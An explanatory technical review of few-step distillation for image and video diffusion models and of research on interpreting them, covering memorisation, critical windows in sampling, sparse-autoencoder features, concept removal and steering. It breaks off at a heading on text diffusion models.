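Large text-to-image models now commonly run in four steps. *Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026) adapts MeanFlow to distil FLUX.1-dev. Its four-step student scored higher on HPS, a preference measure, than the 50-step teacher and earlier four- and eight-step students. The method also worked on HunyuanImage 3.0, a much larger generator. HPS doesn't test whether the student keeps the teacher's variety, so the result is better evidence of how single images look than of fidelity to the teacher.

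Video models stand to gain more from few-step generation. For a five-second clip from the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, four network runs would take about 76 seconds, compared with 31 minutes for the full sampler. *HorizonFlow* (2026) needs only 600 training iterations. Applied to NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B, it used 9,216 captions, 72 videos generated by the teacher and no real video. The student scored higher than both NVIDIA's own four-step version and the 35-step teacher, which needs 70 network runs because of guidance. Apple has released two-step video models with 1.3 and 14 billion parameters. According to the *FastFrames-L* page, they generate 480p video at interactive speed.

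Distilling video models involves the same choice between following the path and matching the outputs. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyFlow*, found that video models distilled with the consistency method often get worse when given more steps, and trained a flow map instead. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* keeps the consistency target and adds distribution matching to sharpen the results. Models of up to 14 billion parameters distilled this way generate in one to four steps, with quality close to that of DMD2, a leading output-matching method, and noticeably more variety.

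AnyFlow 2.0, which the same NVIDIA group posted on 3 December 2026, combines path supervision and output matching at a finer level. Maier (2026) explains the mechanism in *Four Steps Instead of Thirty-Two*. The student has a small extra output that describes a curved path within each large jump, so one network run also yields several intermediate states. Training compares the student's direction at each of those states with the teacher's, and the distribution of the states with the one the teacher would produce. Earlier combinations applied path supervision to states derived from the teacher and output matching to states the student had produced, so the two objectives could conflict.

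A measurement on a 33-billion-parameter model for video with sound supports the design. When a student trained only on the path was cut from 16 sampling steps to 4, a measure of how far its intermediate states strayed from the teacher's rose from about zero to 10.46. Adding distribution matching reduced it to 7.81. The states still stray considerably, and the teacher's directions are less reliable at states it rarely saw in training.

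The preprint compares four-step students with 32-step teachers. On the image generator FLUX.3, the student scored 56.23 on a general benchmark, against 56.46 for the teacher. On Wan2.1 with 14 billion parameters, all the distillation methods had quality scores within a few tenths of a point of each other. Diversity scores for videos made from the same prompt differed more. AnyFlow 2.0 scored 25.41, about 12% above the 22.65 and 22.55 of two earlier combined methods.

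That score is the distance between the videos in a network's feature space, and Maier notes that useful and useless variety can both raise it. The preprint includes no study with human viewers, and the method's developers picked their own checkpoints by eye when comparing it with earlier methods. Training takes more computation than path-only distillation because of the extra denoiser, and the experiments ran on 16 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators. Most of the tests used four steps, so it is unclear whether the gain in variety would hold at one or two.

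## Why is the learned reverse process hard to explain?

FID and preference scores judge a model by the pictures it makes. An explanation has to account for how the pictures come about, and people use the word for answers to at least four questions:

- Which training examples shaped this output?
- Which internal features of the network stand for which things in the picture?
- What computation led from the noise to the result?
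- If someone changes the model or the sampler, does the output change as the explanation predicts?

The optimal denoiser is easy to explain for a dataset with only two members, +1 and −1. At x = 0.5 and σ = 1 it outputs 0.462, which is 0.731 × (+1) + 0.269 × (−1). The output is a weighted average of the two examples, and the weights, which come from a softmax, show how much each example contributes. If −1 is removed from the dataset, the formula gives an output of 1. The denoiser has no learned features to interpret. A large trained network does, and it doesn't come with an account of what those features represent, how they produce the output, or how each training example affects it.

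*Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 studies that try to explain diffusion models, chosen from 1,489 records up to March 2025. Of these, 35 analyse the model's compressed or internal representations, 16 trace outputs to training data, and 14 study how the image develops during sampling. All but eight concern images. Most examine U-Nets, but the large image generators have since moved to transformers.

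### A perfectly trained network would only copy

A sampler that uses the optimal denoiser ends every run on a training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that anything original in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to minimize its training loss. Besides knowing the loss function, we therefore need to explain how the trained network misses the minimum and why its errors produce sensible new pictures.

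Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when models start copying their training images. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces, shrunk to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, and generated 10,000 faces at intervals during training. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

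The networks began generating good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many images they trained on. They began copying training images after about 300 steps per image in the training set, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. By the same rule, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before it could generate good faces.

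Larger datasets delay copying, and not only because the network sees each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. Copying still started later with larger datasets, in proportion to their size.

Bonnaire and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the optimal denoiser. At very low noise it returns the nearest training image, so as x moves from one training image towards another, the output stays fixed at the first image and then jumps to the second. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions early in training and abrupt changes like these late. A network trained on faces therefore stays close to a smooth function that would suit faces in general for a long time, and only later fits the jumps specific to its training images. A simplified network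 that they could solve mathematically shows the same two stages. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent the jumps and never copies training images.

The learned reverse process is harder to explain because the architecture, loss and data don't determine which function the network learns. Training time also matters. In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, a network trained on 1,024 faces produced new faces at 200,000 steps and some copies of its training images at a million. Wider networks reached both stages in fewer steps. These experiments used small images, networks of 1 to 16 million parameters and a simpler optimiser than most developers use. With the usual optimiser, on synthetic data, both stages came much earlier. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced some of their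 training images.

### One set of weights, many tasks

A denoiser has to use one set of weights to do different things at different noise levels. Given x = 0.5, the two-point denoiser should output 1.000 at σ = 0.25, effectively choosing one of the two points, and 0.020 at σ = 5, close to their average.

*Exploring Time Conditioning in Diffusion Generative Models from Disjoint Noisy Data Manifolds* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a network doesn't receive the noise level σ as an input. If the same noisy image could have come from two noise levels with different correct outputs, the network's output has to fall between them, and image quality with DDIM drops badly. Without this input, models trained on straight paths do much better than DDIM, because the noise level can usually be estimated from the noisy image itself. With 3,072 independent noise values, the estimate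 of σ is accurate to within about 1.3%. The network can therefore behave differently at each noise level without receiving the level as an input, so an inspector can't find what changes its behavior by looking for a separate input.

A description of the learned reverse process that is accurate for one part of sampling can be wrong for another, so anyone who finds a meaningful feature at one noise level has to check it again at the others. To predict the outputs of convolutional networks, Kamb and Ganguli had to reset the size of the neighbourhood that each output pixel depends on for every noise level. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) studied small networks trained on a toy grid and on handwritten digits. Early in sampling, the statistical links between distant pixels spread as a simple equation for random motion predicts. Near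 the end, samples move abruptly towards the closest training examples.

### Critical windows

A 50-step sampler produces its output through 50 evaluations, each working on the result of the previous ones. A small change at one step passes through all the later steps, which may erase or magnify it.

We can calculate this exactly for the two-point dataset with a random sampler that makes no errors. From state x, the sampler ends at +1 with probability w, the denoiser's weight on +1. If we stop a run, copy the state and let both copies continue with fresh noise, they end at the same point with probability w² + (1 − w)². The table gives this probability averaged over the states that occur at each noise level. The last column shows how many percentage points the chance of ending at +1 rises when we push every state towards +1 by a tenth of the noise level.

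| Noise level σ | Two copies end at the same point | Effect of a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 72% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.02 |

The nudge has the most effect at intermediate noise levels. At high noise, the fresh noise added in later steps outweighs it, and at low noise the state is already too close to one of the two points for the nudge to move it to the other.

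Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, found the turning point of this example from the forces on the state. They multiply the data by a factor θ that shrinks as noise is added. Early in sampling, the random sampler pulls every state towards 0. This pull vanishes near 0 when θ⁴ + 2θ² = 1, which gives θ = 0.644, or σ = 1.19 in the notation used here. Below that noise level, the sampler pushes states away from 0, to one side or the other. They compare this to a magnet becoming magnetized in one direction as it cools.

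If the early steps only pull states back to the centre, a sampler could skip them and start later from fresh noise. They then tested this on trained image models. On every dataset they tried, FID stayed roughly level, and sometimes improved, as they moved the start later, then worsened sharply past a threshold.

A critical window is a short stretch of sampling in which the sampler settles some property of the output. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) splits sampling into three regimes, assuming many dimensions, many training examples and an optimal denoiser. In the first, nothing about the output is settled. The second begins at speciation, when the sampler settles on a class, and it then develops features of that class without favouring any single training example. The third begins at collapse, when the sampler settles on one training image.

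Speciation happens when the noise is about as strong as the data's variation along its main direction. In the two-point dataset, this happens at σ = 1, where two copies agree 78% of the time. Biroli and colleagues ran the copying test on networks trained on pairs of image classes, such as pandas and seashores. Agreement rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted moment in all five datasets. On their pixel scale, the predicted noise level was about 1.4 for 16-by-16 ImageNet pictures and 7.7 for 64-by-64 scenes. They expect this level to keep rising with image size, which fits the finding by Duan and colleagues that FLUX determines an image's composition at very high noise.

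For data spread equally in every direction, their formula puts collapse at

σ = (spread of the data) / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, an optimal denoiser locks on to one example while the noise is still 12 times as strong as the data. Delaying that until noise and data are equally strong would take 2^1536 examples. Photographs vary far less freely than this, so the real figures are milder. The formula does show why a network that generates new pictures cannot be close to the optimal denoiser at low noise.

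Large text-to-image models have windows too. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, made 250 pictures of cars with 500 steps of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They added noise back to each finished picture, denoised it again, and used CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score, to label the car's size, its colour intensity and the background. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25% when they added 490 steps of noise instead of 480. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490, and the share that kept its colour fell more gradually, between 450 and 470. Sampling runs from step 500 down, so background and size settle first and colour a little later. In 200 portraits made from the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician", the share that kept the same gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% within four steps.

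Diffusion models seem to reliably settle coarse features before fine ones, but the exact window of noise levels in which each feature is settled is harder to predict. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) paused an image model at each noise level and restarted it 12 times from there. Theory correctly predicted the order of the decisions, such as whether to draw a vehicle or an animal before which animal to draw, but not the noise levels at which they happened. Theorems about these windows also assume well-separated groups. Li and Chen point out that colour, height and orientation vary continuously, so their theorems don't cover these features.

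Li, Karan and Chen (2025) prove in *Blink of an eye* that critical windows arise in any generator that narrows a broad group of possible outputs to a smaller one, including language models that write one word at a time.

### What the intermediate pictures show

Sampling software often displays a preview at each step, usually the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image. At high noise, this estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have led to the current state, so it is misleading to read the series of previews as a plan that gradually becomes sharper.

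In the two-point dataset, the estimate at x = 8 and σ = 10 is 0.08, which resembles neither data point. A deterministic sampler that makes no errors will always go from there to +1, while a random sampler will end at +1 only 54% of the time. The estimate is the same in both cases, so a viewer can't tell from it whether the outcome is already fixed.

The estimate can also mislead later in the run. At x = 0.5 and σ = 1, it is 0.46, closer to +1, yet 27% of random runs from that state end at −1. Similarly, an image model's preview could look like a blurry panda in a run that ends with a seashore. Biroli and colleagues' copying test shows that this happens in trained networks. Before speciation, two runs from the same state agree on the class only about half the time, so the state can't yet determine the class.

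With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final picture, but nobody can tell from the preview what that picture will be. The only general way to find out is to run the remaining steps. Latent-space models add another complication because their decoders were trained on clean latents. When a decoder renders an averaged latent, some of the result may come from the decoder rather than the latent, as Lu and colleagues suspected with Stable Diffusion.

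### Inside a single evaluation

The network's internal computation is hard to study partly because it produces so much data. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 24 blocks, and each produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every one of 4,096 image patches. An image usually takes 56 network runs, which produce about 5.5 million lists, not counting those for the words of the prompt.

The numbers in a list aren't labeled with what they represent. Most are non-zero for most inputs, and a network that represents more concepts than there are numbers in each list must use the same numbers for several concepts. One number can then respond to unrelated things, and a concept can be spread over many numbers and patches. Sparse autoencoders, covered in the next section, are an attempt to separate the concepts.

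Even the term "latent space" is ambiguous. Lakhani and colleagues found researchers using it for the noisy images, for the compressed codes that latent diffusion models work on, and for the activations inside the network. A claim that some direction in "latent space" corresponds to age or smiling could refer to any of the three.

Guidance makes the process harder to explain because it exaggerates the difference between a run with the prompt and one without. Suppose the guidance strength is 7. One feature contributes 1.0 to the velocity with the prompt and 0.9 without it, and another contributes 0.2 with the prompt and 0 without it. After guidance, their contributions are 1.6 and 1.4. Someone inspecting only the run with the prompt would rank the first feature as five times as important, though the two matter almost equally to the picture. FLUX Dev approximates guidance in a single run, so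 its weights make this comparison implicitly and it can't be inspected directly.

### Do visible steps make a diffusion model easier to inspect?

Diffusion models are arguably easier to inspect than generators that make a picture in one pass, such as GANs, because they produce a state at every step, where a researcher can pause, change something, and continue. Li and Chen call critical windows highly convenient for interpretability because they let a researcher concentrate on the part of the run where a property emerged. *Blink of an eye* goes further and describes the windows as the steps responsible for a given property.

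An experiment in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) supports this. Ambrogioni measured how an ImageNet generator responds to small wave-like changes in its input, and found the noise level at which its resistance to broad, image-wide changes was weakest. He predicted that guidance would have the most effect there. To test this, he generated 40 images for each of ten classes with strong guidance switched on for a short stretch around that level, and another 40 per class with it on for an equally long stretch at a random level. For almost all the classes, a separate classifier recognised the intended class more clearly when guidance came at the predicted level.

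This intervention has a predicted effect, as the fourth question requires. But the comparison may make the prediction look better than it is, because Ambrogioni drew the random levels uniformly in σ. If they covered the usual range up to 80, nine in ten fell above σ = 8, where guidance may have little effect. A comparison with the best of several fixed levels would be a harder test. He also warns that latent models, which include most large generators, may behave differently, because his theory relies on the network treating every part of the image alike.

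Even accurate timing explains only part of how a model generates an image. The portraits of laboratory technicians show at which steps Stable Diffusion settles gender, but not which training photographs made one gender more likely, which activations represent the choice, or how the network computes it. Li and Chen also had to choose gender and car colour before they could measure them, so their method can't discover properties that nobody thought to label.

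Adding noise to an image and then denoising it can give weak evidence of whether the image was in the training set. Li and Chen did this with CIFAR-10 images and guessed that those that came back closest to the originals were training images. This method scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a method based on the network's prediction errors scored 0.91. Neither method shows which training images influenced a new image.

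Researchers can also make the intermediate states easier to read. Lakhani and colleagues point to Cold Diffusion, a model that replaces random noise with changes such as blurring or masking, so that every state is a recognisable degraded picture. A viewer can then see at which step a blurred shape becomes a dog, but a researcher still has to examine the network that sharpened the image to find out why it became a dog and not a cat.

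## What has been found by looking inside trained models?

Researchers study how a trained denoiser works by recording its activations while it generates an image, looking for patterns in them, and then changing the activations to see how the picture changes. The last step is necessary because an activation can be high whenever the picture contains a dog without the network using it to draw the dog.

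### Attention maps, bottleneck directions and causal tracing

The early text-to-image models process the prompt through cross-attention layers, which give every word a weight for each patch of the image. The weights for one patch add up to one. Collecting the weight on "dog" from every patch gives a map of where that word had the most weight. Raphael Tang and others showed in 2022 that these maps pick out the objects named in the prompt. They don't show how much the word contributed, because a word can have a large weight and still add little to the patch. Alec Helbling and others reported in 2025 that in diffusion transformers, comparing the outputs of the attention layers gives much sharper maps than the weights do. Lakhani and colleagues also cite work by Dombrowski and others in which fine-tuning a model for better performance made attribution less faithful.

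The small grid in the middle of a U-Net is called the bottleneck. Diffusion transformers don't have one. Mingi Kwon and others found in 2023 that adding a suitable direction to the activations there changes one attribute, such as a smile, in many different images. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found that two blocks on either side of the bottleneck predicted an image's layout more accurately than the bottleneck did. Their edits at the bottleneck also had to be very strong, probably because the U-Net's shortcuts carry information around it.

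Causal tracing is a way to find where a network stores a fact or a style. The experimenter runs the network on a prompt, then again with noise added to the words, and copies activations from the first run into the second, one component at a time. If copying one component's activations restores a style that the noise removed, the network may store it there. Samyadeep Basu and others tried this on early versions of Stable Diffusion in 2023. They traced visual knowledge mainly to the first layer of the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and found it spread throughout the U-Net. A year later, the same group reported that causal tracing could not locate such knowledge in newer models such as SDXL. They instead gave a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest, which reliably changed styles, objects and facts. Cywiński and Deja relied on that result to choose which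 blocks to study in *SAeUron* (2025).

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained on a denoiser

Most of these tools need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find features before anyone names them.

Take the list of activations a that one block produces for one image patch at one step. Many studies use what the block adds, its output minus its input. The SAE computes

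z = TopK(W_enc(a − b))

â = W_dec z + b

Here z has one entry per feature and usually has many more entries than a. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, so â is a weighted sum of at most K directions plus a fixed offset b. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make ‖a − â‖² small. A small extra penalty brings unused features back into use.

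Suppose each activation is just two numbers and the SAE has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. With K = 1, the SAE can use only one direction, so it describes the activation as the third feature at strength 5. If dogs tend to produce activations along that direction, the third feature becomes a "dog" feature, although neither of the two original numbers stands for dogs.

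Researchers check an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that â reproduces. A high figure can mislead, because a few directions can carry nearly all the variance in a layer, and an SAE can reproduce those and still miss the rest. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step image generators, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in at least 64 different images, the minimum the researchers required to characterise a feature by its examples. Subtracting the average activation before training usually made the SAEs use more of their features.

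Researchers name features after training. Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 prompts and ran object detection and segmentation software on them. They gave a feature an object's label if the area where the feature was active and the object's area shared more than half of their combined area. This method scales to thousands of features and doesn't need a language model to guess what a few dozen pictures have in common. But it can only assign labels for objects the software can detect. To find features for cartoons, beaches and paintings, they went back to inspecting by eye the images that activated each feature most strongly.

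*CASL* (2026) fits a small linear map that links selected SAE features to concepts people have defined, then tests each one by intervention. The feature names are better grounded, but the map covers only the listed concepts, so it loses the SAE's main advantage, which is finding concepts nobody specified in advance.

### One dictionary or fifty?

A sampler with 50 steps produces 50 sets of activations from each block, and the activations change as the noise falls. Researchers have handled these steps in several ways when training an SAE to learn a set of features, called its dictionary.

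Tinaz and colleagues trained 18 separate SAEs, one for each combination of three moments in the run, three blocks and the two guidance passes. Each fits its own moment well, but feature 1722 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 1722 in the next, so they had to match features across steps by comparing their labels. Cywiński and Deja trained a single SAE on activations pooled from all 50 steps, without giving it the step each came from. Victor Shea-Jay Huang and others also shared one dictionary across steps in their method, TIDE, but let the SAE shift and rescale its input according to the step.

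*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) shares a single dictionary of 10,240 features across four blocks of SDXL as well as all 50 steps, with 20 features active at a time. A small adapter for each block converts its activations to a common form, and a correction that depends on the step raises or lowers each feature's activity. The shared SAE has 28.1 million parameters in total, compared with 104.9 million for four separate SAEs of the same width.

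It leaves 40.0% of the variance unexplained, and the four separate SAEs leave 49.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Lei and Yao ran SAEs built for a one-step version of the model in that setting, without guidance. The 40% figure is more useful. It means that a description of SDXL in terms of these features omits two-fifths of the variation in what the blocks add, and nobody knows whether the omitted part affects the image.

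Using one dictionary let Lei and Yao follow a concept through the sampling run. At the start, most of the activity linked to an object such as a train or a horse came from an early block of the U-Net. That block's share then fell, while the shares of the middle block and a later block rose. In the early block, the overlap between a concept's five strongest features and its five strongest at the first step dropped from 0.746 to 0.485. A description of where SDXL represents "horse" therefore has to specify the step as well as the block.

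### When layout and style become fixed

Tinaz and colleagues used their SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to predict where objects would appear in the finished picture. For 5,000 new prompts, they looked up the labels of the features active at each position and marked the positions whose labels were closest to a word in the prompt. They then compared the marked area with the object's outline in the finished picture.

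Features from the bottleneck at the first of 50 steps gave an overlap of about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match, although the preview image at that step shows nothing recognisable. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the picture, so the information must already be there in some form. This result shows that a person can read a little of it without running the other 49 steps. It is hard to say how much from 0.26 alone, because photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, and a guess that always marked the middle would also overlap somewhat. By the middle of the run, the predictions had nearly stopped improving.

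They then intervened. To force an object into one quarter of the picture, they added its features' directions to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else:

new activation = old activation + β × (sum of the object's feature directions), inside the chosen quarter

For style, they added a single feature's direction at every position. The effects depended on when they did it.

| Stage of the run | Moving an object | Changing the style |
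|---|---|---|
| Early | works, with a strong push | changes the layout, style doesn't appear |
| Middle | fails, distorts the image | works, layout stays |
| Late | minor local changes | minor texture changes |

In one of the middle-stage failures, pushing "book" into the top left corner turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book in the scene stayed where it was.

The order agrees with the critical windows that Li and Chen measured in Stable Diffusion 2.1. This evidence is more direct, because Tinaz and colleagues changed something specific inside the network, but they worked at a single block with three objects and three styles. A failed edit in the middle of the run may mean that the layout is fixed by then, or that an edit at the bottleneck can no longer overcome the information that the shortcuts carry around it. They acknowledge this leakage as a limitation of their method.

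### Removing a concept

If a feature stands for a concept, suppressing it should remove the concept and leave the rest of the picture alone. Cywiński and Deja built SAeUron to do this. To find the features for a concept, they compare prompts that contain it with prompts that don't:

score = (feature's share of all activity with the concept) − (its share without it)

SAeUron targets the features with the highest scores. During sampling, whenever a target feature is more active than usual, SAeUron multiplies its activation by a negative number. This pushes the model's activations away from the concept, which is a stronger intervention than deleting the feature.

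They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles, 20 objects and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw them. A classifier checks whether the unwanted concept is gone and whether the other styles and objects are still recognisable.

| Method | Styles: removed | Styles: average score | Objects: removed | Objects: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
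| SalUn (retrains selected weights) | 86.3% | 90.6% | 86.9% | 94.3% |
| ESD (retrains with negative guidance) | 98.6% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

The average score combines removal with preservation. SAeUron was the best of ten methods on styles. On objects it came second, far behind SalUn, mostly because removing an object damaged the picture's style, which the classifier recognised correctly only 76.8% of the time. Cywiński and Deja used the same settings for every style but tuned them separately for each object. SAeUron was also robust to prompts optimised to bring back a removed concept.

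In another of their tests, a simple classifier using only the chosen features, fewer than two per object on average, could tell which object the network was drawing at most of the steps. But the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than chance. Information about the object is spread throughout the dictionary, so a feature's correlation with an object is weak evidence that the feature represents it. *SAEmnesia* (2025) makes a related criticism of SAeUron, that training without labels can spread one concept over several features. It instead trains the SAE with concept labels, so that each concept is concentrated in fewer features.

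Lei and Yao found that feature 6223 in their dictionary is among the ten strongest for cat, dog and horse, and barely active for their other concepts. Its activation follows the body of a four-legged animal. Someone who tested only horses would have called it a horse feature, but suppressing it would also have affected cats and dogs. When Lei and Yao removed a horse or a motorcycle from an image, a person with a similar outline sometimes appeared in the same place, presumably because the early steps had already fixed the shape. When they removed a green truck, the green stayed in the background.

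Their strongest result is on suppressing nudity. On 142 prompts from a standard safety test, a detector flagged 59 images from the original SDXL, 16 after the best earlier method in the comparison, and 1 with SharedSAE. That last detection was a bare foot. Styles were harder to remove. Raising the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 per block weakened cyberpunk, Monet and other styles but didn't fully remove them. The cyberpunk style spreads neon light, reflections and wet streets across the whole picture, so Lei and Yao's filter against features that are active nearly everywhere tends to discard the ones that matter. The choice of features also depended on the random seed. For the same concept, the top-ten lists from different seeds had an overlap of only 0.525, so Lei and Yao averaged over several seeds.

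Running an SAE inside the sampler added 10% to sampling time in Cywiński and Deja's many-step model. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, measured 73.3% for the same method on a one-step generator, and they warn that editing activations directly can leave visible artefacts. A user who downloads the model can also leave the SAE out. Xiahou and colleagues therefore use the SAE only once, to work out what a block's output should have been without the concept, and then retrain that block to produce it. The finished model has no SAE and runs at its original speed.

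### Training on what a linear prediction misses

If each sampling step has its own dictionary of features, a feature can't be followed through the run, while a dictionary shared across steps still describes each step separately. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) wanted features that each describe a whole trajectory over time and also show when something new happened.

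The obvious way to train an SAE across steps is to join a patch's activations from all the steps into one long list. Yeung and colleagues did this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using what the bottleneck's cross-attention layer adds at six steps of a 50-step run. But activations at neighbouring steps are much alike, which caching also exploits, so an SAE trained on the long list uses most of its features to describe content already present at earlier steps.

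They remove that content first:

1. Rescale the activations at each moment to a common scale.
2. For each pair of neighbouring moments and each of the 64 positions in the grid, fit a matrix W_i and an offset c_i so that W_i a_(i−1) + c_i predicts a_i as well as possible. This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
3. Keep the part the prediction misses, r_i = a_i − (W_i a_(i−1) + c_i), called the residual.
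4. Train one SAE on the joined list (a_0, r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5).
5. To see what a feature does to the original activations, start with its first part and carry it forward, multiplying by W_i at each moment and adding the feature's own part for that moment.

For example, suppose the activation is a single number, and the prediction is always 0.9 times the previous value. If an input of size 1 enters at the third moment and then decays as predicted, the activations are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. An SAE on the raw activations needs a feature that spans four moments to describe this, while an SAE on the residuals needs one that acts at a single moment.

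Training on residuals has a drawback. If the second SAE gets the new arrival wrong by 0.1, the error carries forward as 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 when the activations are rebuilt. Yeung and colleagues show that training on residuals amounts to training on the raw activations with an error measure that counts mistakes in what changes, not in what is present. As they predicted, their SAE did better on residuals and worse on raw activations.

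| Design | Variance explained, residuals | Variance explained, raw | Timing accuracy, all features | Timing accuracy, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE on residuals of the whole run | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One SAE on the raw whole run | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| A separate SAE per moment, on residuals | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| One dictionary shared across moments | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

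The linear prediction alone explains 0.67 of the variance at the five later moments, compared with 0.57 for assuming that nothing changes. When the SAE can use the true activations from the previous moment, adding its features raises the figure from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the SAE trained on raw activations. Most of what can be reconstructed at a later moment therefore comes from the regression, which has no readable features. Its matrices have 524 million coefficients, about nine times as many as the SAE. The SAE's features explain less than a third of the variance in the residuals, so most of what is new at each moment remains unexplained.

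The timing columns come from a test with a known answer. Yeung and colleagues took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, started generating with the first prompt and switched to the second at one of four moments. They compared the SAE's features in the switched run with those in a run that kept the first prompt, and trained a simple classifier to identify when the switch had happened, which random guessing would get right a quarter of the time.

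Their SAE scored 0.45, against 0.31 for the raw version. An early switch changes the image more than a late one, so a classifier might be using only the size of the change. When they removed the size, the raw version fell to 0.27, about chance, and their SAE rose to 0.54. The activations themselves scored 0.60 with the size removed, so the features keep most of the activations' timing information.

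They also estimated the timing without a classifier. Each feature has a profile of when it acts, and adding up the profiles of the five features that changed most gave the correct moment in 60% of cases. The raw version was correct in 25%, because it placed nearly every switch at the first transition.

Separate SAEs for each moment did better still, scoring 0.63, when the classifier could use all the features. This is partly by construction, since a feature that exists only at the fourth moment identifies that moment whenever it is active. With only five features, the two designs performed about equally. The per-moment SAEs also provide no way to follow one feature across the run.

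Some of the advantage depends on the measure. By Yeung and colleagues' main measure, which uses the fitted prediction, 64% of their features put at least three-fifths of their activity on a single transition, against 4% for the raw version. When the measure uses plain differences between neighbouring moments instead, the figures are 59% and 37%. The method also worked on a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes. It located a switch of class label there with an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.51 for a TIDE-style shared dictionary and one in three for guessing. But with five features and the size of the change removed, the method and the shared dictionary were equally accurate there as well.

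The study covered one layer of each model under one schedule and used one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per design. The five features that indicate when a change occurred don't indicate what kind of change it was, and it is unknown whether they cause anything by themselves. The study's features worked about as well for steering images as those of the other designs.

### Are the features better than something simpler?

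An SAE takes a lot of work to train, and a plain direction in the activations might do the same job. Studies of language models disagree on this. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, even simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform them. Work by Dana Arad and others suggests a possible cause of the disagreement. A feature that is active when a concept is present may be poor at producing that concept, so the result depends heavily on how researchers select features.

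Few studies of diffusion models include such a comparison, but Xu and colleagues made one. They wrote 1,000 test cases covering 100 changes, such as making a table wooden or a dress red, each in ten scenes. Given a phrase like "red dress", their method finds the feature whose most active image patches best match the words, and adds that feature's direction to the activations inside the outline of the dress at every step. They then use a vision-language model to score how much better the region matches the phrase, and a second measure to check how much the rest of the picture has changed.

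They compared this with two references that have extra information. One generates the target picture from a new prompt. The other uses the target picture's activations minus the original picture's as the direction. These are the results for SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator, with both measures multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Improvement in the region | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 393 |
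| Difference between the two pictures' activations | 38.8 | 147 |
| Best single SAE feature | 33.4 | 166 |

A single feature gave 86% of the improvement that the difference gave, and 78% and 86% on the other two models. That is respectable for a method that doesn't use the target picture. But the simple direction was better on both measures here, and anyone who can write the new prompt can compute it with one extra image. The feature does come with a set of example patches, which a person can check before using the feature.

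The numbers are also best cases, because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each test case and kept the one with the largest improvement. In one example, doubling the strength brought no gain in the region and nearly doubled the change outside it. Choosing features by contrast, with "red dress" minus "dress", gave a larger improvement in the region in every comparison, so part of the weakness of SAE steering comes from how features are selected. But contrast didn't reliably protect the rest of the picture. On SANA, the teacher model of SANA-Sprint, it led to a larger change elsewhere for all 15 dictionaries.

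### Text diffusion models

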